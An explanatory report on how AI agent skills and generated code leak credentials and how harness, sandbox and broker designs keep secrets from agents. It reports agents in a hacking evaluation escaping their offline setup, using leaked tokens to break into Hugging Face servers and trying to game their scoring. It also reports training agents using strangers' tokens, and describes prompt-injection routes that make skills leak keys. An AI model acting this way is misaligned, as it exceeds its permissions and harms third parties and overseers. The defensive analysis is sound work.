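One skill for Google Workspace, for instance, printed an access token and a refresh token after the user logged in. The access token expires, but a program can exchange the refresh token for new access tokens, so a copy of the refresh token could stay useful for much longer.

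#### How the researchers tested the skills

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. Automated searches for code and text that handled credentials narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container and supplied fake credentials, marked so that they could trace any leak to its source. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the material it was processing.

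These tests flagged 1,427 skills. Sending a key to the service that issued it is often legitimate, so three reviewers compared each skill's behavior with its description. They judged 907 skills harmless, 437 careless and 83 malicious.

The 520 affected skills, about 3% of the sample, had 1,708 separate issues. Carelessness accounted for 1,371 of these, and 1,007 of those 1,371 were printed secrets, which is the study's figure of 73.5%. Printed secrets make up 59% of all 1,708 issues, including those in malicious skills.

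| Careless practice | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printing secrets in logs, debugging messages or responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Writing secrets into the skill's own files | 249 | 107 |
| Passing secrets in commands or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving secrets in temporary files, caches or histories | 5 | 5 |

The third practice, in which a script puts a password in the command that starts another program, is easy to overlook. Other programs on the machine may be able to see the full command, and a harness that logs commands will save the password as well.

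The study also reports that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials during normal execution. This is doubtful because its own classification of the test results says that 237 of the careless skills behaved normally on ordinary tasks and leaked only when the researchers planted hostile instructions. That leaves 283 skills that leaked consistently in ordinary use. The 237 are still a serious finding, since they show that injected text can make a skill leak credentials it would not otherwise have exposed.

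The 3% is probably an underestimate for this marketplace, because the automated code search followed secrets only within single functions in Python and JavaScript, and each test run lasted at most two minutes. The sample also weighted unused and popular skills equally, so the share of users affected could be higher or lower.

The researchers recommend that harnesses remove anything that looks like a credential from a program's output before it reaches the conversation. This would catch keys with a recognisable format, such as those of the large cloud providers. It would often miss ordinary passwords, and it would not stop a program from sending the secret somewhere else.

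A secret leaked in a skill is hard to withdraw because people copy skills and publish their own versions. After the researchers contacted them, developers removed secrets from their repositories, but the same secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies.

#### Secrets in AI-assisted code

Secrets also leak when someone publishes code that contains them. GitGuardian, which scans public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) on GitHub, found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Secrets for AI services rose 81%, to about 1.28 million.

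Some of the new leaks come from files that connect agents to their tools. Many agents make these connections through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. This happens partly because popular setup guides tell users to put their keys directly into these files.

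The company also reports a 2025 leak rate of 3.2% for commits that list Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 per 1,000 in December, level with the human rate. GitGuardian notes that the fall followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but it can't separate the model's effect from changes in how people worked.

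The yearly and monthly figures are hard to reconcile. A yearly average can't exceed the highest monthly rate, yet 3.2% is slightly more than 31 per 1,000. The average should be well below that peak, because Claude Code's use grew from 22 commits in January to 2.16 million in December, when its leak rate was low. The two sets of figures must be based on different counts. December's comparison is the better guide to recent tools, though it is now a year old.

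Commit size also complicates the comparison. From April, Claude Code's commits contained about twice as many lines as other commits on average. If they also contained about twice as many secrets, the rate per line may have been similar.

A vendor's count like this is good evidence that a great many secrets reach public code and that the number is growing, but weaker evidence about the cause. GitGuardian added 105 new detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, so some of the growth in those categories comes from better detection. It also identifies Claude Code commits by their co-author line, so AI-assisted commits without one may be counted in the comparison group. Kenney and colleagues add, about an earlier edition, that a detected secret may never have worked or been abused.

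The count also does not show who put the secret there. The model may have written a key into the program, or the developer may have pasted it into the chat and asked the model to include it. GitGuardian stresses that the developer decides what to commit. The skills study found signs of AI assistance in 72% of the cases where developers had written secrets into a skill. Without the same figure for skills that contain no secrets, this does not show that AI assistance made the mistake more likely.

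### Credentials that agents went looking for

In the cases so far, a person made a mistake or set a trap. Agents have also searched for and used credentials without being asked.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. It did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that it never intended to release, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they gained it, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises and went to look for them there.

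The technical report that OpenAI later published describes the credentials that the agents found on the way.

| Credential | Where the agents found it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Hugging Face user tokens | A public dataset | Users' accounts, with permission to publish |
| A user's credential for another storage service | Already exposed in public | Space for the agents' files and for more credentials |
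| Cloud storage keys | The environment of a Hugging Face server | A storage area in a public cloud |
| Temporary cloud role credentials | The metadata service of a Hugging Face server | Information about that server |
| A secret for a tool that manages access to clusters | Hugging Face's Kubernetes system | A list of about 54 destinations, and read access to the inventory of one cluster |
| VPN and code repository credentials | Hugging Face's compromised infrastructure | Private source code |

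To enter Hugging Face's internal systems, the agents had to combine the 14 user tokens with flaws in the company's software. They got more credentials from each system they entered. Some came from a process's environment and the metadata service, both of which generated code can often reach on an ordinary cloud machine. The agents eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository and proposed merging the change, but it was never included in a release.

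Permissions limited what some of the credentials could do. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a server's temporary role to read information about that server. It then tried to list the rest of the cluster and read its stored secrets, but the system refused both requests. Elsewhere, agents found credentials with far greater powers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that the company's services used. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials and advised all its users to replace their access tokens. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the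 same incident.

The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. According to OpenAI, they used one account to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read from the other two.

#### Deliberate pursuit and simple error

The agents accessed these accounts deliberately. After finding the 14 tokens, an agent checked that they worked and could write to Hugging Face, then posted them on an improvised message board for other agents. Some agents also recognised that they might be going too far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's written reasoning: "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." The agent described this as arguably unauthorised and risky, and weighed those doubts against its goal of finding a solution.

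The agents' goal was a test score rather than credentials. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a separate inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned channel. The agents developed a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI found that this extra work did not improve their scores, because its scoring system lacked a check that the agents had read about online.

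An agent can also expose a credential by mistake. While trying to find out why a program won't start, it may print every environment variable and so copy an API key into the conversation. Anthropic reports that more capable models misread situations less often and make fewer mistakes, but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Its own models, for example, have searched a project's Git history for the answers to a coding test. A Claude Code feature that reviews actions before they run catches roughly 83% of such overeager behaviour.

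The difference affects which precautions help. An error mostly exposes credentials the agent comes across during the task, so moving a key out of the project folder may be enough. An agent that keeps trying to finish the task can search other folders, test whatever it finds and use one credential to get another. Hiding the key then adds little protection, and the owner has to put it where the agent's code can't reach it.

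#### Lowered safeguards and ordinary tasks

OpenAI wanted the ExploitGym tests to measure the most the models could do, so it reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the classifiers that normally block such tasks. In later experiments, OpenAI gave models the same exercises with the instructions and harness of its commercial products, and their tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. These results are preliminary and come from the company that makes the products, but they are a good reason not to treat the July incident as typical of a coding agent in an office.

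Lowered safeguards for hacking tests don't explain every case. On 13 May, in a training run that had nothing to do with hacking, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It had permission to browse the internet. After several searches failed, it used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face token to look for the file on Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents in another research run found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. One agent then used a token to set up a small web application that could relay its traffic.

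In those runs, an agent used someone else's credential for an ordinary task, with no attacker and no request to test anyone's security. The models were still in training and lacked many of the checks in OpenAI's products, so the runs don't show how often a finished product would do the same.

The agents in May found their tokens on the public internet, but a coding agent on a developer's machine doesn't have to look as far. If the shop's agent lacked permission to read one of the logs and found a colleague's AWS key in an old deployment script, that key could let it read the log. Nothing in the file would indicate that the key was meant for another job, and AWS would record the request under the colleague's key.

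## How architectures differ in what generated code can reach

Whether the shop's agent could come across a colleague's AWS key depends on where its commands run. Teams arrange the harness, the generated code and the secrets in five main ways. The table compares what generated code can do with the shop's four credentials under each arrangement. The agent in the comparison fetches logs, queries the orders database and uploads a fix to GitHub.

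| Arrangement | Model API key | GitHub token | Database password | Cloud access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boundary, on a developer's machine | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Sandbox around shell commands only, with default settings | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Harness and code together in one container or virtual machine | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable |
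| Harness and code in separate environments | Out of reach | Readable | Usable | Out of reach |
| Separate environments with a broker | Out of reach | Usable | Usable | Out of reach |

"Cloud access" means the execution role on a cloud machine, or the AWS keys in the home directory on a developer's own machine. In the first three rows, each credential is in its usual place. In the last two, the harness fetches the logs and submits the database queries, while the generated code runs Git in its own environment. The entries would differ with other choices. For example, if the shop attached a role to the machine that runs the code, the code could read the role's credentials wherever the harness ran.

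### No boundary on a developer's machine

Suppose an engineer at the shop opens a terminal, sets the model API key as an environment variable and starts the harness in the project folder. The harness runs every command under the engineer's account, so a generated script can read all four of the shop's credentials in their usual places. It can also read credentials unrelated to the shop, such as the engineer's personal SSH key, and send them to any address the laptop can reach.

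Ubl and Arora call working without a boundary today's default. Claude Code and Cursor, another coding agent, both come with sandboxes, but users often have to turn them on. Working without a boundary is convenient because tests can connect to the database, Git can log in, and command-line tools can use saved passwords.

A team can keep this setup and move only the secrets to a broker, which adds them to outgoing requests. Ubl and Arora see this as an easy first step because the team doesn't have to restructure anything else. A script can no longer copy the moved secrets, but it can use them through the broker and can still read every other file on the machine. The broker has to run under a different account or on a different machine, or the script could read the secrets there.

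### A sandbox around shell commands only

Claude Code's Bash sandbox restricts the commands that the harness runs without moving the harness itself. The operating system limits the file and network access of each command the model requests, and of any process that command starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS, where it is built in, and a program called bubblewrap on Linux. On Windows it works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows.

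Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. A user can turn it on with the command `/sandbox` or in a settings file. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless another setting makes Claude Code exit instead.

A sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. By default it can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. All its network traffic must go through a proxy on the user's machine, which checks each destination against a list of allowed hosts that starts out empty. If a host isn't on the list, the user's permission mode determines whether Claude Code asks the user, leaves the decision to a classifier or allows the connection.

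The shop's credentials are all still readable, and the sandbox mainly makes them harder to send out. This is useful but incomplete, because anything a command prints still goes into the conversation, and a host that the user approved for one purpose may also accept stolen data.

#### What stays outside the sandbox

| Part of Claude Code | In the Bash sandbox? | What restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the processes they start | Yes | The operating system |
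| Built-in tools for reading, editing and fetching web pages | No | Claude Code's permission rules |
| Local MCP servers, hooks and helper commands | No | Only the limits on the user's own account |

A sandbox setting that hides the .env file from shell commands doesn't stop Claude's file-reading tool from opening it. If the model reads the database password that way, it can write the password into a script. A permission rule against reading the file protects it better because, according to Anthropic's settings reference, Claude Code applies such rules to sandboxed commands as well as to the file-reading tool.

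Claude Code starts local MCP servers and hooks as ordinary programs with the user's full access. A malicious one could read any credential the user can read, even when the sandbox is on.

#### Denying and masking credentials

Claude Code also has credential settings, in which the owner lists a file or an environment variable and chooses one of two modes. In `deny` mode, sandboxed commands can't read the credential. In `mask` mode, they read a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to hosts the owner has allowed.

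| Mode | Environment variable | File on Linux or WSL2 | File on macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Claude Code removes it | Commands can't read it | Commands can't read it |
| `mask` | Commands see a placeholder | Commands see a copy with a placeholder | Commands can't read it |

These settings first appeared in version 2.1.187 of Claude Code, according to the programming blog Arrange Act Assert. Anthropic gives 2.1.221 as the first version that can mask files. The settings protect only what the owner lists, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials.

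Masking depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt outgoing traffic. Without that setting, Anthropic explains, the command still receives only the placeholder, so its login fails but the secret is not exposed. A mistake in the pattern that marks the secret part of a file can be more serious, because if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default, though the owner can block it instead.

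A project's own settings file can deny access to a credential but can't mask one. That restriction makes sense because masking authorises the proxy to send a real credential somewhere, and the project may come from a stranger.

The shop could also use a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading users' files outside the working folders. That would protect the AWS keys in the engineer's home directory. The shop would have to deal separately with the GitHub token and database password, which are in the project folder, and the model API key, which is in the environment. Denying access to the Git configuration would stop Git from working in the sandbox, so it would be better to remove the token from the repository's address first.

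A list of files can also miss copies of a secret elsewhere on the machine.

#### Commands that run without the sandbox

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try to run it again outside. In Manual mode, the user has to approve the retry. In auto mode, a classifier decides, and in the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs without approval. If the user has already set a rule allowing the command, that rule also covers the unsandboxed retry. Owners can turn these retries off with strict sandbox mode.

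Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice gives an idea of which ones end up there:

- Docker doesn't work in the sandbox.
- Git can't connect over SSH on macOS.
- The command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail to verify secure connections on macOS.
- Most database clients can't connect at all, because they ignore the proxy.

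Nearly all of these tools log in to something, so the excluded commands tend to be the ones that use credentials. An excluded command runs with the user's full access. If it runs a script in the project folder, Claude can edit that script and so run its own code outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore recommends keeping exclusions narrow and requiring approval each time such a script runs.

Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. It suits supervised work, but Anthropic considers it insufficient on its own for fully unattended sessions, because the file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it.

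### Harness and code in one container or virtual machine

Putting the whole of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine brings those remaining parts inside the boundary. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, users who turn off approval requests entirely should always do this or use the sandbox runtime, which applies the same kind of restrictions as the Bash sandbox to the whole Claude Code process. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine is common in other products too. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that running the harness in the same container as the files it works on causes several of the difficulties teams have with scaling and securing agents.

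The shop's engineer starts a container, mounts the project folder and gives the harness its API key. The harness sends the model a prompt, receives a command and runs it in the same container. The command can't access the engineer's home directory or the personal SSH key stored there. But the agent needs cloud access to fetch logs, and the code can read whatever role or keys the shop supplies for that purpose.

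A container that holds both the harness and the generated code protects the laptop's other files, which are outside it, but not the harness's secrets. The harness needs its API key to call the model, so the key is normally in the container too, often under the same account as the code. As Ubl and Arora put it, a shared sandbox doesn't protect the agent from its own generated code.

A shared sandbox also has to allow everything the harness needs. For instance, the sandbox runtime has to let Claude Code contact Anthropic's API and write to its own configuration folders. Generated code in the same sandbox gets most of that access too, even if it only sorts a spreadsheet.

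One partial remedy is to run the Bash sandbox inside the container, so that shell commands have tighter limits than the harness. In a container without special privileges, this requires a weaker sandbox mode, which exposes information about other processes that the normal mode hides. Anthropic advises using this mode only where the outer container provides enough isolation.

#### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

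Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, originally ran entirely in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine could access only the folder the user had selected and a settings folder. Anthropic kept the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store, and gave the virtual machine a separate token with reduced permissions for each session. Generated code might be able to steal that token, but it would allow less access than the user's own credentials, and it could expire or be invalidated without affecting them.

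One security advantage of running everything inside Cowork's virtual machine was that no program there had the authority to run a command outside it. Claude Code's harness, by contrast, can run a command outside its sandbox, so an injected prompt or a tired user can lead it to do so.

Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine because any failure while the machine was starting made Cowork unusable. With the loop outside, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because generated code still runs inside the virtual machine. That seems right as long as the harness can't run the model's commands directly on the host.

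#### A shared sandbox with a broker

A broker can keep secrets out of a sandbox that the harness shares with generated code. Docker Sandboxes, for example, are small virtual machines that can hold an entire coding agent. In Docker's design, a proxy adds model provider credentials to requests from the sandbox. The harness can call the model without holding the key, so a generated script can't copy it.

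The script can still use the key, because its requests go through the same proxy. It could run up usage on the shop's account for as long as the sandbox runs. To prevent that too, the shop has to separate the harness from the code.

### Harness and code in separate environments

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes how the company made this separation in Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers. In the first version, one container held the harness, the environment where code ran and the session (the log of everything that has happened so far). This was simple to build because the harness could edit files directly and the engineers didn't have to design connections between separate services.

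It was also fragile. If a container failed, its session was lost. When a session got stuck, an engineer could investigate only by opening a shell in the container. The container often held a customer's data, so in practice the team couldn't debug the session.

The container also held credentials, so an attacker's injected instruction only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic worried mainly that an attacker could use the stolen tokens to start and direct new, unrestricted sessions. The restrictions on the original agent's sandbox would then no longer matter. Anthropic describes this as a risk and doesn't report that it happened. It chose to put the tokens out of reach rather than rely on narrower permissions.

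#### The `execute(name, input)` interface

In the new version, the harness runs outside the container and treats it as a tool. If the model wants to run a project's tests, the steps are as follows:

1. The model returns a tool call that contains the test command.
2. The harness calls `execute(name, input)`, where the name identifies the tool and the input is the command.
3. The container runs the command and returns its output as a string of text.
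4. The harness adds the text to the conversation and calls the model again.

If the container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can try again in a new container. The session log is stored separately from both the container and the harness, so a new harness can take over if the old one crashes. Anthropic notes that the harness works the same way whether the environment behind the function is a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator.

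The container only receives a command and returns text, so it doesn't need the harness's environment variables, files or keys. A script that searches the whole container finds only what someone put there for the task.

Even when the sandbox is separate from the harness, a returned test result or log can contain an injected instruction, and the model may respond with a tool call that the harness carries out using its own credentials.

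#### Whether the Git token stays in the container

Some credentials may still be in the code's environment because the code needs them. Anthropic's April post leaves it unclear whether this applies to the repository access token in Managed Agents. The post says that Managed Agents uses the token to copy the repository into the sandbox and then "wire it into the local git remote", so that Git works without the agent handling the token. This could mean that the token is in the Git configuration, where any script could read it, or that Git connects to another service that has the token.

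Anthropic's current documentation, *Accessing GitHub*, confirms that the service uses the token to copy the repository and upload changes, and that API responses never return the token. It doesn't state whether code in the sandbox can read the token.

According to *Managed Agents*, a reference file in circulation in June 2026 that appears to be Anthropic's own guide for coding agents, the token for Git requests never enters the container. The requests go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after they have left the sandbox. A companion file on tools, also titled *Managed Agents*, gives the same account and describes the arrangement as a deliberate security boundary.

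The token is therefore probably usable but not readable, though the service has changed since June. For example, the June file lists the token as required, but the current documentation lists it as optional. A customer who needs certainty could start a session with a token for an empty test repository and check whether that token appears in the Git configuration or the environment.

#### OpenAI's two keys

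OpenAI's Agents API also keeps the agent's main credential, the developer's application key, away from generated code, but it deliberately leaves a weaker credential in the sandbox. The application key can create and control sessions and request model output. With further permissions, it can also manage vaults, where an agent service stores credentials. Someone who stole this key could do much of what Anthropic feared a thief could do with its own tokens.

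The executor's environment key is the weaker credential. It can only connect an environment to OpenAI's service. A thief might still be able to use it to connect their own machine, so the owner should revoke the key if they suspect it was stolen.

Anthropic said it aimed to make tokens unreachable from the sandbox, while OpenAI accepts that the key is readable and limits what it can do. The difference may come partly from where the code runs. Anthropic starts the containers for Managed Agents itself. OpenAI's executor can run on a developer's own machine and needs some credential to prove which account it belongs to.

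OpenAI's approach works only if the environment key is the only secret there. For third-party credentials such as the shop's GitHub token, OpenAI recommends a broker where possible. It also recommends separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data, because separating code from the harness doesn't isolate customers' code from each other.

### Separate environments with a broker

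The shop's generated code has to log in to GitHub to upload a fix. If the shop only separates the environments, it has to either put the GitHub token where the code can read it or have the harness do the upload. With a broker, the shop doesn't have to do either.

Ubl and Arora rank this combination as the most secure of the architectures they compare. Separation keeps the harness's secrets away from the code, and the broker lets the code use other credentials but not copy them.

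Several companies keep a GitHub token outside the sandbox in this way. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines managed by Anthropic, which says that a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token and issues a narrower credential for use inside the machine. Generated code may be able to read the narrower credential, so its permissions still matter. An organisation that runs these sessions on its own servers is responsible for protecting the Git credentials. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* describes a similar design for agents on Google's Gemini API, in which the sandbox has only a dummy token.

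These brokers mostly handle web requests. Database clients generally use other protocols, so a broker made for GitHub may not be able to log in to the shop's database. This is why, in the table at the start, the harness submits the queries.

No arrangement makes the files that generated code writes safe, and programs outside the sandbox may later trust and run them.

### What separation costs

#### Compatibility

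Ubl and Arora report that few people use the sandboxes in desktop coding agents, because they can cause compatibility problems. They give no figures, but Anthropic's long list of commands that fail in its sandbox makes the explanation plausible. Developers set up their laptops over years, with tools that rely on saved logins and direct connections to local servers. On Linux, for example, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect directly to a test database on the same laptop, so a developer who needs that connection has to run the command outside the sandbox.

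Separating the harness from the generated code is easier in the cloud, where a team can prepare a virtual machine with exactly the software the code needs. Ubl and Arora argue that this can even improve compatibility. They also consider the change straightforward, because the harness already passes commands to a tool and a developer only has to send them to another machine.

That is probably true of a harness that only runs commands, but less true of one that also edits files directly or assumes that a login in one place works everywhere. Keeping every credential out of the sandbox can also rule out useful tools. As of June 2026, according to the companion file to *Managed Agents*, customers couldn't run the command-line tools of AWS, Google Cloud or the payment company Stripe with a login inside the sandbox, because the service had no way to give such programs a credential.

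#### More services to run

A team that separates the harness, the code environment and the broker has to run all three and maintain the connections between them, and each part can fail. Anthropic found that the established isolation software in its products was dependable and that the part that failed was a proxy it had built itself. A small team may therefore be safer using its sandbox provider's broker than writing its own.

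Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies often install security software on employees' computers to detect suspicious activity, but this software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. In response, Anthropic let administrators export event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. A company that moves its agents into virtual machines may therefore have to collect logs from inside them.

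#### Speed

Separation doesn't necessarily slow an agent down. In the first version of Managed Agents, every session waited while a container started, copied the repository and fetched pending events, even if the session never ran code. In the new version, the harness can call the model first and request a container only when it needs one.

Anthropic reports that the median wait for a response to start fell by roughly 60%, and that the 95th-percentile wait, which only one session in twenty exceeds, fell by more than 90%. The waits fell because containers are set up later or not at all, so a service whose sessions all need a container immediately would probably gain less. According to *Managed Agents*, a session with an attached repository has to wait until the repository is in place.

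A harness spends most of its time waiting for the model, while generated programs tend to run in short bursts. Ubl and Arora argue that a team can therefore save money by paying for each separately. The savings depend on the provider's prices, and Vercel has an obvious interest in the argument, but a second environment needn't double the bill.

Separation adds modest overhead for the shop, whose agent already runs in the cloud. Its harness can keep the model key, fetch the logs and submit the queries, and send everything else to a second machine without a cloud role. On an engineer's laptop, the Bash sandbox with its credential settings is a reasonable choice for supervised work. For unattended work, a container without the home directory protects more of the laptop, but the engineer should give it only credentials whose loss the shop could tolerate.

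## Credential brokers: authenticated requests without handing over the secret

A credential broker lets generated code use a token without reading it. How well this works depends on how requests reach the broker and what the broker does with them.

### One request to GitHub

Suppose the agent has uploaded its fix and written a short script that asks GitHub to open the pull request. In the sandbox, the environment variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` contains only a placeholder. The request then goes through these steps:

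1. The script puts the placeholder in the request's `Authorization` header, where GitHub expects a token, and opens an encrypted connection to `api.github.com`.
2. The broker answers in GitHub's place. The encrypted connection ends at the broker, which can therefore read the request.
3. The broker checks whether the owner has approved the token for `api.github.com`.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real token.
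5. It opens a second encrypted connection, this time to GitHub, and sends the request.
6. GitHub creates the pull request, and the broker passes the reply back to the script.

The script gets the same reply it would get with the real token. If it sends the contents of `GITHUB_TOKEN` to another server, that server receives only the placeholder.

OpenAI's documentation on vaults (its name for stored sets of credentials) includes an example that also tests whether a sandbox can use a GitHub token without holding it. A command in the sandbox requests the account's details from GitHub and receives them, but printing the token's variable shows only a placeholder. Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, suggests the same check with a placeholder that starts with `ghp_`, as many real GitHub tokens do.

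### The certificate that the sandbox has to trust

Step 2 would normally fail. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, a server proves its identity with a certificate. A program accepts the certificate only if it trusts the certificate authority that signed it. No public authority should issue the shop's broker a certificate for `api.github.com`, so the broker acts as its own authority, and whoever sets up the sandbox adds that authority to the sandbox's trusted list.

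The broker's certificate-signing key is also a valuable secret, because a thief who had it and could intercept the traffic could impersonate any website to programs that trust the broker's certificate authority. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that Vercel's firewall creates a separate authority for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops. The firewall decrypts a connection only if the owner has set a rule for that host that requires decryption.

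Infisical's proxy runs on the developer's own computer. On macOS, it adds its certificate authority to the user's login keychain so that tools such as GitHub's command-line program accept its certificates. Programs outside the agent may use the same keychain, so a stolen signing key could do more harm on the developer's computer than in a temporary sandbox.

The script sees only the broker's certificate, so it can no longer verify for itself that it is connected to GitHub. The broker has to check GitHub's certificate in step 5, or it might send the token to an impostor. Varlock is a tool for managing secrets on a developer's machine. Its documentation, *Credential proxy*, says the proxy refuses to add a secret to a request that is unencrypted or going to a server it can't verify through a public authority. OpenAI and Docker also add brokered credentials only to encrypted requests.

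### Placeholders and headers

Some brokers write the whole authentication header, while others replace a placeholder in the request with the secret. The two methods differ in what happens when the code supplies its own credential.

Docker Sandboxes normally use the first method. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a proxy on the user's computer matches each request to a service, such as GitHub, and overwrites the authentication header. The value of the credential variable in the sandbox doesn't matter, but some agents won't start if it's empty, so Docker suggests a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`. Vercel's firewall likewise adds the headers the owner specifies, or replaces them if the code has already set them.

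Overwriting matters because a malicious script can include the attacker's working credential. Suppose a planted log entry leads the shop's agent to write a script that contains the attacker's GitHub token. If the broker added a header only when one was missing, the script could upload customers' records to a private repository in the attacker's account. A list of permitted hosts wouldn't stop the upload, because the agent needs GitHub. Overwriting the header replaces the attacker's token with the shop's, which normally can't write to the attacker's repository.

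Swapping placeholders alone doesn't give this protection, because a request with the attacker's token contains no placeholder to swap. Overwriting can miss requests too. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that an owner can limit a rule to certain paths or methods, but a request to the same host that matches no rule passes through unchanged. To prevent this, the owner has to add a final rule that rejects everything else.

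A broker that swaps placeholders also has to limit where in the request it does so. If it replaced them in the body as well as the headers, a script could post a GitHub comment containing the placeholder, and the published comment would contain the real token. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends replacing placeholders only in headers where the service allows it, because agents often build request bodies from the material they are working with. But if the owner omits this setting when creating the credential, Anthropic's service replaces placeholders in both places.

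In August 2026, Docker's *Manage credentials* said that the proxy replaced the placeholder for a custom secret (one set up outside Docker's usual list of services) anywhere in the request. The proxy now replaces it only in headers that the owner has chosen or that are on a default list.

### Five ways to send a request through a broker

The GitHub example leaves out how the request reaches the broker. The main methods of routing it there differ in which programs they cover and what those programs need.

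| Method | What it covers | What the program in the sandbox needs |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected base address | Requests to one service | A setting for the service's address |
| Proxy set by environment variables | Web requests from programs that use the variables | Support for the variables, and trust in the broker's certificate |
| Transparent interception | Web requests from almost any program | Trust in the broker's certificate |
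| Session token exchanged at a proxy | Requests to services behind that proxy | The proxy's address and a token for the session |
| Tool server that makes the call | The operations that the tool offers, over any protocol | The tool's name and inputs |

#### A redirected base address

Many programs that call a single service let the user change the address they call. Anthropic's deployment guide describes this for Claude Code, which can send its model requests to a local proxy instead of directly to Anthropic. The proxy can read these requests, so it can add the API key before forwarding them over an encrypted connection. Nobody has to install a certificate, but the setting covers only calls to the model.

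*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system in which a second container runs beside each agent and holds the keys for the model, GitHub and other services. The agent sends its model requests to this container at a local address. The design followed an audit that found credentials in shell settings, .env files and configuration files that any user could read. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the second container, within limits on their destination, rate and size, but doesn't get the keys.

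#### A proxy set by environment variables

The standard environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` direct programs to send their web traffic through a proxy. This setup covers many services, including ones that a script chooses itself. But an ordinary proxy forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it, so a broker also needs the certificate arrangement described above.

Programs don't have to use these variables. Anthropic notes that curl, pip, npm and Git do, while the `fetch` function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores them by default. Newer versions of Node.js have a setting that makes `fetch` use them.

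#### Transparent interception

Transparent interception redirects traffic at the network level, so programs don't need proxy settings. Vercel does this with Linux networking on the host, outside the virtual machine, where code in the sandbox can't change it.

Loganathan (2026) gives the main argument for this method in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*. Agents run programs that the developer didn't write or choose, so a platform can't rely on all of them to respect `HTTP_PROXY`. In a similar system from Cloudflare (2026), the developer writes a short function that runs outside the sandbox and adds the credential. The function can identify which sandbox sent the request, so it can add different credentials when two customers' agents make the same request.

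The drawback is that the platform has to control the network, which is easier for a virtual machine or a container than for one program on a laptop.

#### A session token exchanged at a proxy

With this method, the agent's side holds a token that works only at the proxy. Anthropic uses this method in Managed Agents for tools that connect through MCP. When Claude calls such a tool, a proxy receives a token associated with the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service. The harness never receives the credential, so a flaw in the harness wouldn't reveal it.

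The proxy has to make the session token much less useful than the credential behind it. If the token worked from any machine for months, stealing it would help an attacker nearly as much as stealing the credential.

#### A tool server that makes the call

In the last method, the model names an operation, such as "upload this branch", and a program outside the sandbox carries it out with its own login. This works with any protocol and avoids intercepting encrypted traffic. However, somebody has to write a tool for each kind of operation, and existing scripts and command-line programs can't use the method without changes.

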